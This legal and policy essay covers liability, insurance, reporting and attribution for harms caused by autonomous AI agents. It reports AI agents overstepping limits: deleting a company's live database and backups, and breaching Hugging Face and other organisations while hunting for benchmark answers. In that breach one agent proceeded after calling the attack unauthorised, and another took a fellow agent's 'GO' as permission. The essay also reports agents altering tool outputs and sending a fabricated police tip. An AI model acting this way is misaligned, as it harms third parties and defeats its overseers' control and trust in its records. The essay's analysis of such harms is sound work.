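# Legal and institutional preparation for harms caused by autonomous AI agents

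## Agents, harms, and the difference between prevention and preparedness

An AI agent is a software system, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking steps of its own through tools, accounts or other software. Legal and institutional preparation for the harms that agents cause means settling certain matters before anything goes wrong: who will answer for the damage, where the money will come from, whom the companies involved must tell, and who will step in to stop the agent. Lawyers, insurers and officials already do this for car crashes, chemical spills and computer break-ins. Whether the same arrangements will serve for agents became a practical matter in 2026, when AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others hacked companies and meddled with government websites without their makers' knowledge, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*

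### What an agent is and who stands around it

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a reporter at The Washington Post, logged an experimental OpenAI agent called Operator into his online grocery account. The agent spent $31.43 of his money on eggs. Fowler had never authorised it to buy anything by itself, and OpenAI had built safeguards to stop it from making purchases without express permission (Haykel 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). The mistake cost Fowler money because Operator had a login and a means of payment, whereas a chatbot making the same mistake would only have produced incorrect text.

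That access separates agents from earlier AI products. An agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out, sometimes for hours with nobody watching, and it needs credentials and accounts to do anything useful, as the law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The official US definition is similar. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines agents as systems that take in information, interact with their surroundings and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". NIST's recent documents use the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI), so its "SI agents" are AI agents. Agency is a matter of degree. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, measures it by how vague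 a goal the system can work from, how much its actions can affect, and how far it adapts when circumstances change.

In the egg case, OpenAI both trained the model and ran the agent, and the only person who lost money was the user. Most cases involve more people. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking software to car-rental businesses. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and that it erased the database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them. TechRound reported that when customers arrived to collect cars, staff could not match them with bookings.

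This case includes the four roles that recur throughout the subject. Anthropic is the developer, the firm that trains the model. Cursor is the operator, the firm or person that runs an agent built on the model; many statutes and scholars say "deployer" instead. PocketOS is the user, who gives the agent its task. The traveller at the rental counter is a third party, someone the agent harms who has no contract with the developer, operator or user. The rental businesses were also harmed, but they are not third parties because they had contracts with PocketOS. Railway fits none of the four roles, though its system carried out the deletion.

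Definitions of these roles vary. Interface counts everyone who shapes the agent upstream as a "developer", including the firms that build the software around the model, because a victim can't reasonably be expected to work out which of them had control. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act*, a US bill, has separate sections on developer liability and deployer liability. Cursor and Anthropic would therefore answer together under Interface's grouping, whereas a court applying the bill would consider them separately.

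### Prevention and preparedness

Prevention covers any measure that makes harm less likely. For AI agents, that means testing, safeguards and rules on development. Preparedness means making arrangements in advance for harm that happens anyway. With burglary, for example, a better lock is prevention, while preparedness includes a law that makes burglars repay the value of what they steal, theft insurance, and police who come when called.

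Preparedness for agent harms has five parts, each of which answers a different question.

| Part | Question | After a burglary | After the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Who owes the victim, and on what ground? | The burglar owes the value of the goods | Does Anthropic, Cursor, PocketOS or Railway owe the traveller anything? |
| Insurance | Who agreed beforehand, for a premium, to carry the loss? | The theft insurer | Does any firm's policy cover an act by software that nobody ordered? |
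| Compensation | What does the victim get if the party who owes cannot pay, or nobody can find that party? | Money from a public fund for victims of crime, where one exists | Who pays if the firm at fault has no money? |
| Reporting | Who must tell whom, and how soon? | The householder tells the police and the insurer | Must Cursor or Anthropic warn other customers, or a regulator? |
| Response | Who stops the harm and repairs the damage? | The police, then a locksmith | Who cuts off the agent's access and restores the records? |

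Both prevention and preparedness failed at PocketOS when an AI coding agent deleted its production database and backups. Hackread attributes the deletion to the agent's misuse of a root token, a credential with unrestricted powers. A narrower credential could have prevented it. The backups were a form of preparedness, but they failed because the same command could reach them. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

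Official documents do not always use the words this way. NIST sorts its ten voluntary practices into the stages prepare, detect, respond, recover and report, but its "prepare" stage includes limits on what an agent may reach, which is prevention in the sense used here. Other advice is closer to preparedness. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on adopting agents. In the passage that TinyFish quotes, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This helps a company about to install an agent, but does little for people who did not install one, such as the traveller at the counter. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue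 AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's practices also leave victims dangerously exposed. The list partly supports him, since one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties but none is about paying them.

### Civil and criminal, contract and tort

Liability is legal responsibility for an act, or a failure to act, that harms someone. In a civil case, the injured person sues, usually for damages, which are money to compensate for the loss. A court can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court for an injunction temporarily barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and can seek punishment such as a fine or prison. Panellists at a Congressional Internet Caucus event said prosecutors must generally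 prove a state of mind, such as intent, although some statutes require only recklessness (Keith 2026, *Panel*). One event can lead to both kinds of case. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would expose firms that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something.

An AI agent cannot be a defendant. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that the law treats software as an object, and that only legal persons such as owners, manufacturers and users can be liable. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official on the caucus panel, likewise said that lawyers will go after companies rather than models.

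Civil liability between parties to an agreement is mostly a matter of contract. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to buy ten chairs at $100 apiece. The agent gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair a thousand times, so the customer spends $100,000 instead of $1,000. If the contract with the agent's provider caps damages at $12,000, the customer recovers that amount and bears the other $87,000 of the overspend. The cap may not apply if a court finds that the provider was grossly negligent. Providers write these terms, and some strongly favour themselves. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

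Such a clause binds only the people who agreed to it. The traveller did not, so has to turn to tort law, which covers civil wrongs even between people who have no contract with each other. Its two main standards are negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking is liable to a customer who falls in, because the fall was foreseeable and the owner could have shut the hatch. Under strict liability, taking care is no defence, so a dog's owner may have to pay someone it bites despite having taken every reasonable precaution. Both examples come from Interface, which also warns that tort claims usually require a material loss and that courts may not count a purely economic one, such as the earnings from a job somebody failed to get. A traveller who lost only a day's business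 because they had no car could therefore lose the claim, however careless the firms had been.

All of this applies after harm has occurred. Lawmakers can also impose duties beforehand, as they do with speed limits. The EU's AI Act largely does this. Providers of high-risk systems must assess risks, govern their data and arrange human oversight, and those who deploy the systems have duties of their own, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains. British law on self-driving vehicles combines both approaches. A vehicle needs official authorisation before it may drive itself on the road. If it causes a crash, an insurer pays the victim promptly and afterwards recovers the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. Interface recommends a similar scheme for agents but concedes that in 2025 no such cars were yet on British roads, so nobody knew how well the scheme worked.

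The White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). One argument for this approach is that a company usually knows its own systems better than a regulator does, and the threat of damages lets it choose the cheapest precaution. But a lawsuit works only if the victim can prove the case and the defendant can pay, and even a successful one does not undo the harm. Relying on lawsuits also leaves open which company pays, the subject of *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

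### Why agents might strain these rules

Commentators disagree about how well existing law handles harm caused by AI agents. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, says there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to the law, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds legal gaps that are widest for model developers. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who’s to blame?* takes the middle position that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes and that the hard cases begin when delegation turns into loss of control. Four claims about what makes agents different underlie the dispute. Each needs testing, since some legal scholars cited in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) would treat harm by an agent like harm from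 any badly designed product.

One claim is that no human chose the harmful act. Nobody asked for the PocketOS deletion; according to the OECD's summary, the agent misread a routine task. This is an obstacle to any criminal charge that depends on intent, and it complicates negligence, because people are expected to guard only against harms a reasonable person would foresee. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, replies that people made choices all along the way. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* lists five layers of these choices: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken afterwards. The negligence question depends largely on how precisely someone had to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone could have predicted that this agent would delete this database on that afternoon, but it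 is much easier to predict that a coding agent with power to delete might one day delete the wrong thing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) contends that, because of published incidents, deployers should already know about this kind of harm.

A second claim is that when separate companies train the model, build the software around it and run the result, a victim may be unable to prove that any one of them caused the harm. Interface calls this the "many hands" problem. Delegation among agents makes it worse. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, imagines a person giving a task to an agent that splits it among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct what happened. The claim is strongest where nobody kept records. PocketOS is weaker evidence for it, because Crane could name every company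 in the chain the day after the deletion. Naming them did not settle how they should divide the loss, but courts have long divided damages among several defendants.

Agents also act faster than people can intervene. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may happen too fast for human responders, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This speed is a serious problem for response but less of one for liability. Car crashes are also over in a moment, and courts deal with them by examining what people did beforehand, such as who serviced the brakes or who drove after drinking. For an agent, the equivalent questions are who gave it the credential and who decided it could delete without approval.

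The last claim is that one flaw repeats across many copies, because firms run the same model in thousands of places. Copies can also act together. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports a count of about 700 agents running in parallel in the July 2026 attack on the AI repository Hugging Face. Carmakers that fit a faulty part to a whole model line have the same problem and recall the cars, but software is quicker to fix. Haykel notes that after Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested in December 2021 that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug, Amazon soon released an update to block similar answers. But an update helps only if the company learns of the flaw before the other copies act on it.

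## What counts as a harm caused by an agent: the cases so far

In the cases below, a harm counts as caused by an agent when someone suffers a loss because the agent took a step that nobody told it to take. This excludes misuse, in which a person directs the agent to do damage, such as stealing a company's customer list. It also excludes attacks in which an outsider manipulates the agent, usually by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read.

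Plain malfunction is harder to separate out. An agent that adds up a column of invoices and gets the total wrong has malfunctioned, because it did its assigned job badly. An agent that then pays the invoices without being asked has done a different job. Some cases fall between the two, such as the looping agent that bought a thousand chairs instead of ten. It had been told to buy chairs from that seller at that price, but not nearly so many.

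### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published definitions for this kind of event, which they call a control incident, alongside the ten practices. According to a lawyers' summary in The National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

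The agencies contrast a control incident with a cybersecurity incident, which US law already defines. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or the information on it is the target of a cybersecurity incident. If a thief breaks into a hospital's AI system and copies patient files, that is a cybersecurity incident, but if the hospital's own agent emails the files to a stranger without being told to, that is a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. A control incident need not involve computer security, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised movement of physical machinery.

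The definition leaves room for argument about the egg purchase. Operator acted without instruction and against a limit OpenAI had set, but the action must also be "significant", and the definition gives no figure for that. A company could reasonably classify the $31.43 grocery order as a near miss instead, because the same failure might involve a much larger sum next time.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The agencies therefore count it as instructed when an agent forwards a firm's accounts to a criminal because of an instruction hidden in an email, or when an action comes from a backdoor, a behaviour that someone planted in the model in advance. This exclusion makes sense for finding the cause. A hijacked agent has an attacker whom the police can pursue, and ordinary cybersecurity rules already cover the attack. With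 an uninstructed action, investigators have to look at the agent and the people who built and ran it. Parnes, whose company sells security services, considers the exclusion a blind spot, and the victim's loss is no smaller when a criminal is involved.

The definitions are also limited in scope. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying the guidance is aimed particularly at agents still in testing with reduced safeguards. It may also apply to companies that deploy agents, but they are not its main audience. According to MeriTalk, NIST is separately considering guidance that would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions in a single part. That grouping suits a response team, which has to stop the damage whatever the cause, but a court needs to distinguish between these causes because it is much easier to make a case against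 a person who ordered the harm than against one who did not.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software vulnerabilities. On 11 July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Over the next two days they reached several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

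Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own automated monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had already closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent was responsible, but supposed that an attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely available one.

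OpenAI did not know about this until a security alert on 19 July led it to investigate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had learned of the intrusion within days, but did not learn its source until ten days after the intrusion began. Until then, the event looked like misuse. Hugging Face could not tell from its own records that no human had ordered the attack, because that evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

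That evidence supports calling the attack uninstructed, though a critic could fairly object that OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software and had reduced their safeguards for that purpose. The answer depends on the scope of the task, which did not include Hugging Face, and the agents' reasoning text shows that they could see this limit. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another at first rejected running code on Hugging Face's systems, but proceeded after a different agent posted "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised, treating the post as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part. The October definition counts only directions from the operator or an adversary as instructions, so a go-ahead from a fellow agent does not appear to make an action instructed.

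OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent had internet access it was not supposed to have. This was arguably a control incident, since the agent had breached a restriction OpenAI had set, and it was at least a near miss. On 5 July, after agents' activity had knocked out an internal server, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. The company had monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests.

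The incident also affected a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. On 9 July an agent took control of an application the customer was running there, and the agents later used it as a base for attacks. After the breach, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, which added that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported in late July that Delangue had instead asked OpenAI to release the full records of its agents' actions and provide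 $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had not yet agreed. It isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training and tightened its controls. These steps may protect other potential victims, but they do not reimburse Hugging Face for rebuilding its servers or hiring forensic specialists.

### Breaches that the victims learned about later

Hugging Face's security team caught the intruder, but other organisations depended on an AI company to find out what its agents had done and tell them.

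On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Parnes says one of these systems belonged to a security vendor.

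Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. The test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. This makes the breaches a weaker example of uninstructed action than the Hugging Face case. If someone orders an agent to attack a pretend company and a staff error points it at a real one, the agent may have followed its instructions exactly, and the human mistake is the obvious place to look for fault. The official definition could still cover some of these cases, because the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error.

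The longest delay with a known number of days was in telling the Australian government about a breach. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. According to Parnes, OpenAI told the government in September, 84 days after the breach. He does not describe what the agents saw or changed, so the incident is better evidence of late notice than of the size of the harm.

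Evidence can be lost during delays like this. Parnes notes that organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days. An organisation that did so and learned of an intrusion after 84 days would have six days left to save the records. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, by which time logs kept for only 90 days would have been deleted.

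Some of the incidents involved false information rather than a break-in or theft. An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days. An Anthropic model also filed visa applications. Parnes lists US State Department forms among the things the agents reached, probably referring to the same episode, but he gives no date and mentions no remedy. The harm in both cases falls on officials, who may spend time on a crime that did not happen or an applicant who does not exist.

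The attack on RubyGems, the public library of code for the Ruby programming language, is less clearly attributable to OpenAI's agents than the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI investigated that breach and accepted that its models were responsible. Its August account of the breach mentions RubyGems only once, in an entry for 13 July about a feature of OpenAI's own internal package server, which the agents had compromised. That is not evidence that they attacked the public library. Attributing the attack to them would take other evidence, such as an admission by OpenAI or logs from the library that match the agents' activity.

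Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80 incidents, but he does not list them and has a commercial interest in the problem. The disclosed cases may still be an undercount. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) recounts an investigation of the Hugging Face breach by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found agents altering what their tools reported back in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. If an agent can alter the record of its own actions, a company that relies on that record may miss an incident.

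### Deletions in ordinary use

All the incidents in the last two sections involved companies that develop models, and tests revealed most of them. Agents also cause harm while doing routine work for customers. In these cases the victim usually finds out sooner because they are the one using the agent.

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company whose software lets people build applications by describing them, deleted a user's production database, the live version that a business runs on. Replit's chief executive publicly promised the user a refund. Hua and colleagues stress that this was goodwill, not an obligation. A refund also returns only what the customer paid for the service, which may be very different from the value of the lost data. Liability caps in providers' contracts can produce the same mismatch. OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of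 June 2025 both cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a firm that paid $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 for a database that cost $50,000 to rebuild.

Hua and colleagues also mention an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, that mistakenly deleted emails belonging to a Meta director who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. She was in the same position as any other user who gives an agent access to an inbox.

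Whether these deletions were control incidents or malfunctions depends on how broadly "implicit" is read. The agent that erased PocketOS' database had a credential that allowed the deletion, so on a narrow reading it broke no control and performed a routine task badly. On a broader reading, every business that gives an agent access to its live data has an implicit rule against erasing it, and the agent broke that rule. The broader reading fits the facts better, because nobody who assigns a routine task would expect it to include destroying the company's records. But if every unstated expectation counts as a limit, almost any serious error by an agent becomes a control incident, and the category no longer separates agents that exceed their task from agents that are bad at it.

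The distinction could soon have practical consequences. The National Law Review expects the government's definitions to influence contracts and insurers' application questionnaires. For example, an insurance policy that covered control incidents but excluded malfunctions might pay out after the Hugging Face breach but leave a business like PocketOS disputing whether its incident was a malfunction.

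### The harms by type

Direct losses of money are the smallest group of documented harms. The clearest example is still the egg purchase, although companies also had to pay for investigations and repairs after the breaches. Neither Hugging Face's July notice nor OpenAI's August account states the cost to Hugging Face.

The most common harm is to data, and it takes two forms that call for different remedies. At Replit and PocketOS, agents destroyed data, so the owner needed a backup or the money to rebuild it. At Hugging Face, agents read and copied data, but the company still had its files. No payment or repair can make the copied information private again.

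The outage at PocketOS is the best-documented loss of service and the one that reached furthest beyond the people using the agent. OpenAI's agents also knocked out a server in early July, but the server belonged to OpenAI.

Trust is the hardest of the four to value. After the July breach, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, the credentials that let programs into their accounts, and to review recent activity. Many had probably lost nothing, but each had to do some work because they could no longer be sure. The false police tip and the visa applications do similar damage to public bodies, which need to assume that a person stands behind each form they receive.

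None of these accounts reports a death, a physical injury or a mass financial loss traced to an agent acting without instructions. None involves agents moving physical machinery, which the agencies list as a possible control incident. This is only moderately reassuring, because disclosures by AI companies mostly concern their own tests, and some arrived months after the event. Parnes notes that ordinary businesses keep the records of what agents do inside them, and nobody else can publish those records.

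## Whose act it is: attributing an agent's conduct to a person or company

Attribution means legally treating an agent's conduct as that of a particular person or company. It is separate from fault. If a shop's agent promises a customer a refund, a court may have to decide whether the shop made that promise, even though nobody did anything wrong. If the agent empties the customer's bank account, the court has to decide both whose act that was and whether it was wrongful.

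Some claims don't require attributing the agent's conduct to the company. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other alleged cyberattacks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. People at OpenAI made those decisions, so the state may not need the court to treat the break-in itself as the company's act. Attribution matters more in contract, where a court must find that somebody agreed to the deal, and under rules that make one party pay for another's wrongs.

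### The agent as a tool

The simplest approach is to treat the agent as an instrument, like a website or a cash register, so that its actions count as those of whoever uses it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused a refund. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare.

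Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. After settling attribution, he considered fault. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

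The decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because a small-claims ruling does not bind higher courts and Air Canada never explained its argument. Press reports quoted the airline as calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but the phrase comes from Rivers' summary of what the argument implied. The chatbot was also doing the job Air Canada had given it, answering customers' questions, though it did so badly.

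Attribution is harder when an agent departs from its instructions. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a May 2026 discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out the views of a working group of lawyers, academics, officials and company staff, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. The group agreed that AI agents are not legal persons. When an agent follows its instructions, courts can "look through" it to whoever gave them. When it deviates, there may be no human intention behind the particular act.

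Singapore's courts faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, where a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading algorithm to sell Ethereum at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades should be undone because the other side knew they were a mistake. The majority looked at what the algorithm's programmer knew when writing it, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held that the trades were binding. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the trades as an error. That algorithm followed fixed rules, but an AI agent may make a choice its programmer never considered. IMDA warns that the majority's test could then let a company disclaim responsibility because its agent behaved unexpectedly.

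In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was also at fault.

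If the stranded traveller from the PocketOS case sued Cursor in California, Cursor could not defend itself by arguing that the agent deleted the database on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the traveller's loss, or that whoever left a root token within the agent's reach shared the blame. The statute does not specify which of Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS would be liable, since each of them developed or used the AI.

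Its practical effect may be modest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had won with this defence, and noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet feared that the bill would keep relevant evidence out of court. The enacted text addresses much of that concern by expressly allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault.

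### Agency law and its missing consent

The law of agency determines when the acts of one person, the agent, bind another, the principal, who delegated to them. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), legal scholar Deven Desai and computer scientist Mark Riedl examine whether these rules fit software. They explain that the principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so.

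Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. In one example, a manager tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m., without saying how. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, though others would have charged $100 or $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this because the matter was urgent, the choice was reasonable and the manager had set no limit.

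Apparent authority protects the person on the other side of the deal. It exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead that person to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Ratification happens after the act, when a principal who knows what the agent did accepts it anyway.

A 2026 incident raises questions of actual authority, apparent authority and ratification. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. A human assistant would probably have lacked actual authority for this, because a request for meetings does not ordinarily include permission to spend $31,000. Apparent authority depends on what Heyneman himself had done to make the organisers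 trust the agent, such as letting it write in his name. He told them he could not pay, which is evidence against ratification, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

These rules give sensible answers, but a court applying them directly would have to explain how software consented. Desai and Riedl say software cannot consent. They add that agency law disciplines human agents through the threat of lawsuits, lost pay and dismissal, which do not influence a program. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to honour the deal personally, but software has no money to do so. They conclude that engineers should treat agency law as a list of problems to design against, and that courts should not apply it directly to AI agents.

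One reply is that the agent's lack of consent matters less than whether its principal consented. Heyneman would bear the cost of the sponsorship, so whether he owes the money depends on his consent, which a court can examine without asking what the software agreed to. The agent's consent mainly explains why it owes duties to its principal. On this view, courts could borrow the tests of authority while still treating the agent as a tool. Singapore's working group briefly considered using agency rules but chose to concentrate on contract and tort.

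The consent problem does not arise when the alleged agent is a company. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, on 12 July 2024, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that the company acted as the employers' agent, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The ruling did not establish that Workday had broken the law. If the theory succeeds, a firm that sells AI to employers could itself be liable under discrimination law, even though the employers made the hiring decisions. An annex to the Singapore paper cites the case in raising the question of whether firms that build and sell agents may now have to comply with such laws themselves.

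### Employees and animals

Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Lawyers call the limit on this rule "frolic and detour". The employer will usually have to pay for a crash if a delivery driver turns off the route to buy lunch (a detour), but usually not if the driver takes the van to another city to see a friend (a frolic).

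Yao compares a frolic to "autonomous drift", in which an agent changes its subgoals or takes unvetted steps without checking with the user. A court would use the interaction log to find when the agent left its assigned task. The comparison could leave victims worse off than the original rule does, because someone injured by a driver on a frolic can at least sue the driver, whereas an AI agent cannot be sued. Yao therefore pairs the idea with strict product liability, so that the victim could sue the agent's maker.

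The comparison also fits the best-known case badly. A driver on a frolic serves his own purposes, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers to the test OpenAI had set them. They were more like a driver who speeds to finish his deliveries. Employers often remain liable when an employee does assigned work by a forbidden method, so on this version of the analogy OpenAI would be responsible for the break-in.

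It is also hard to identify the employer of a customer's agent. An employer typically trains, supervises and directs a worker, but in the PocketOS case three companies shared those tasks.

Dogs are a closer match for AI agents in one respect, because they have owners but cannot consent to anything. Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph at Harvard have developed a "canine agentic framework" from English animal law. It sorts agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far a responsible person controls them. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* gives Weinstock's examples.

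| Animal | Danger | Clear owner? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | AI systems in military use |
| Fox | Low | No | A coding agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Someone bitten by a wild animal has no owner to sue, unlike someone bitten by a pet dog. A person harmed by an ownerless AI agent has the same problem, so the Harvard group wants regulation to keep high-risk ownerless agents away from anything dangerous.

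Some of the examples do not clearly fit their categories. Weinstock describes the agent behind the false rumours as having no owner. Yao describes what appears to be the same incident, from February 2026, and reports that the agent did have an operator, who gave it wide freedom and did not review the post before it went out. Harvard Magazine likewise presents the Hugging Face breach as a version of the wolf scenario, although the agents belonged to OpenAI.

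The term "domesticated" conflates whether a victim can identify somebody who is responsible with whether that person could have stopped the agent. Only the first question matters for attribution. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but everyone now knows whose they were, so for attribution they were domesticated, like pit bulls.

### Making the agent itself answer

Weinstock suggests that if an agent cannot be traced to a human, the law could hold the agent itself liable, as it does a corporation. Legal personality is the capacity to have one's own rights and duties, including to sue and be sued.

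The argument starts from a prediction that some harm will come from agents that nobody can trace to a person. This could happen with the long chains of subagents Weinstock describes, or with forgotten agents that keep running after their task has ended, which he compares to stray dogs. The prediction is plausible, but the known cases don't yet establish it. Hugging Face did learn who was behind the attack, and then had to deal with a very large company.

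Compensating the victims of such agents does not require a defendant, although some argue that victims should have somebody to sue. Weinstock himself also proposes industry-funded insurance pools and government compensation funds, which could pay victims without any court treating the software as a person.

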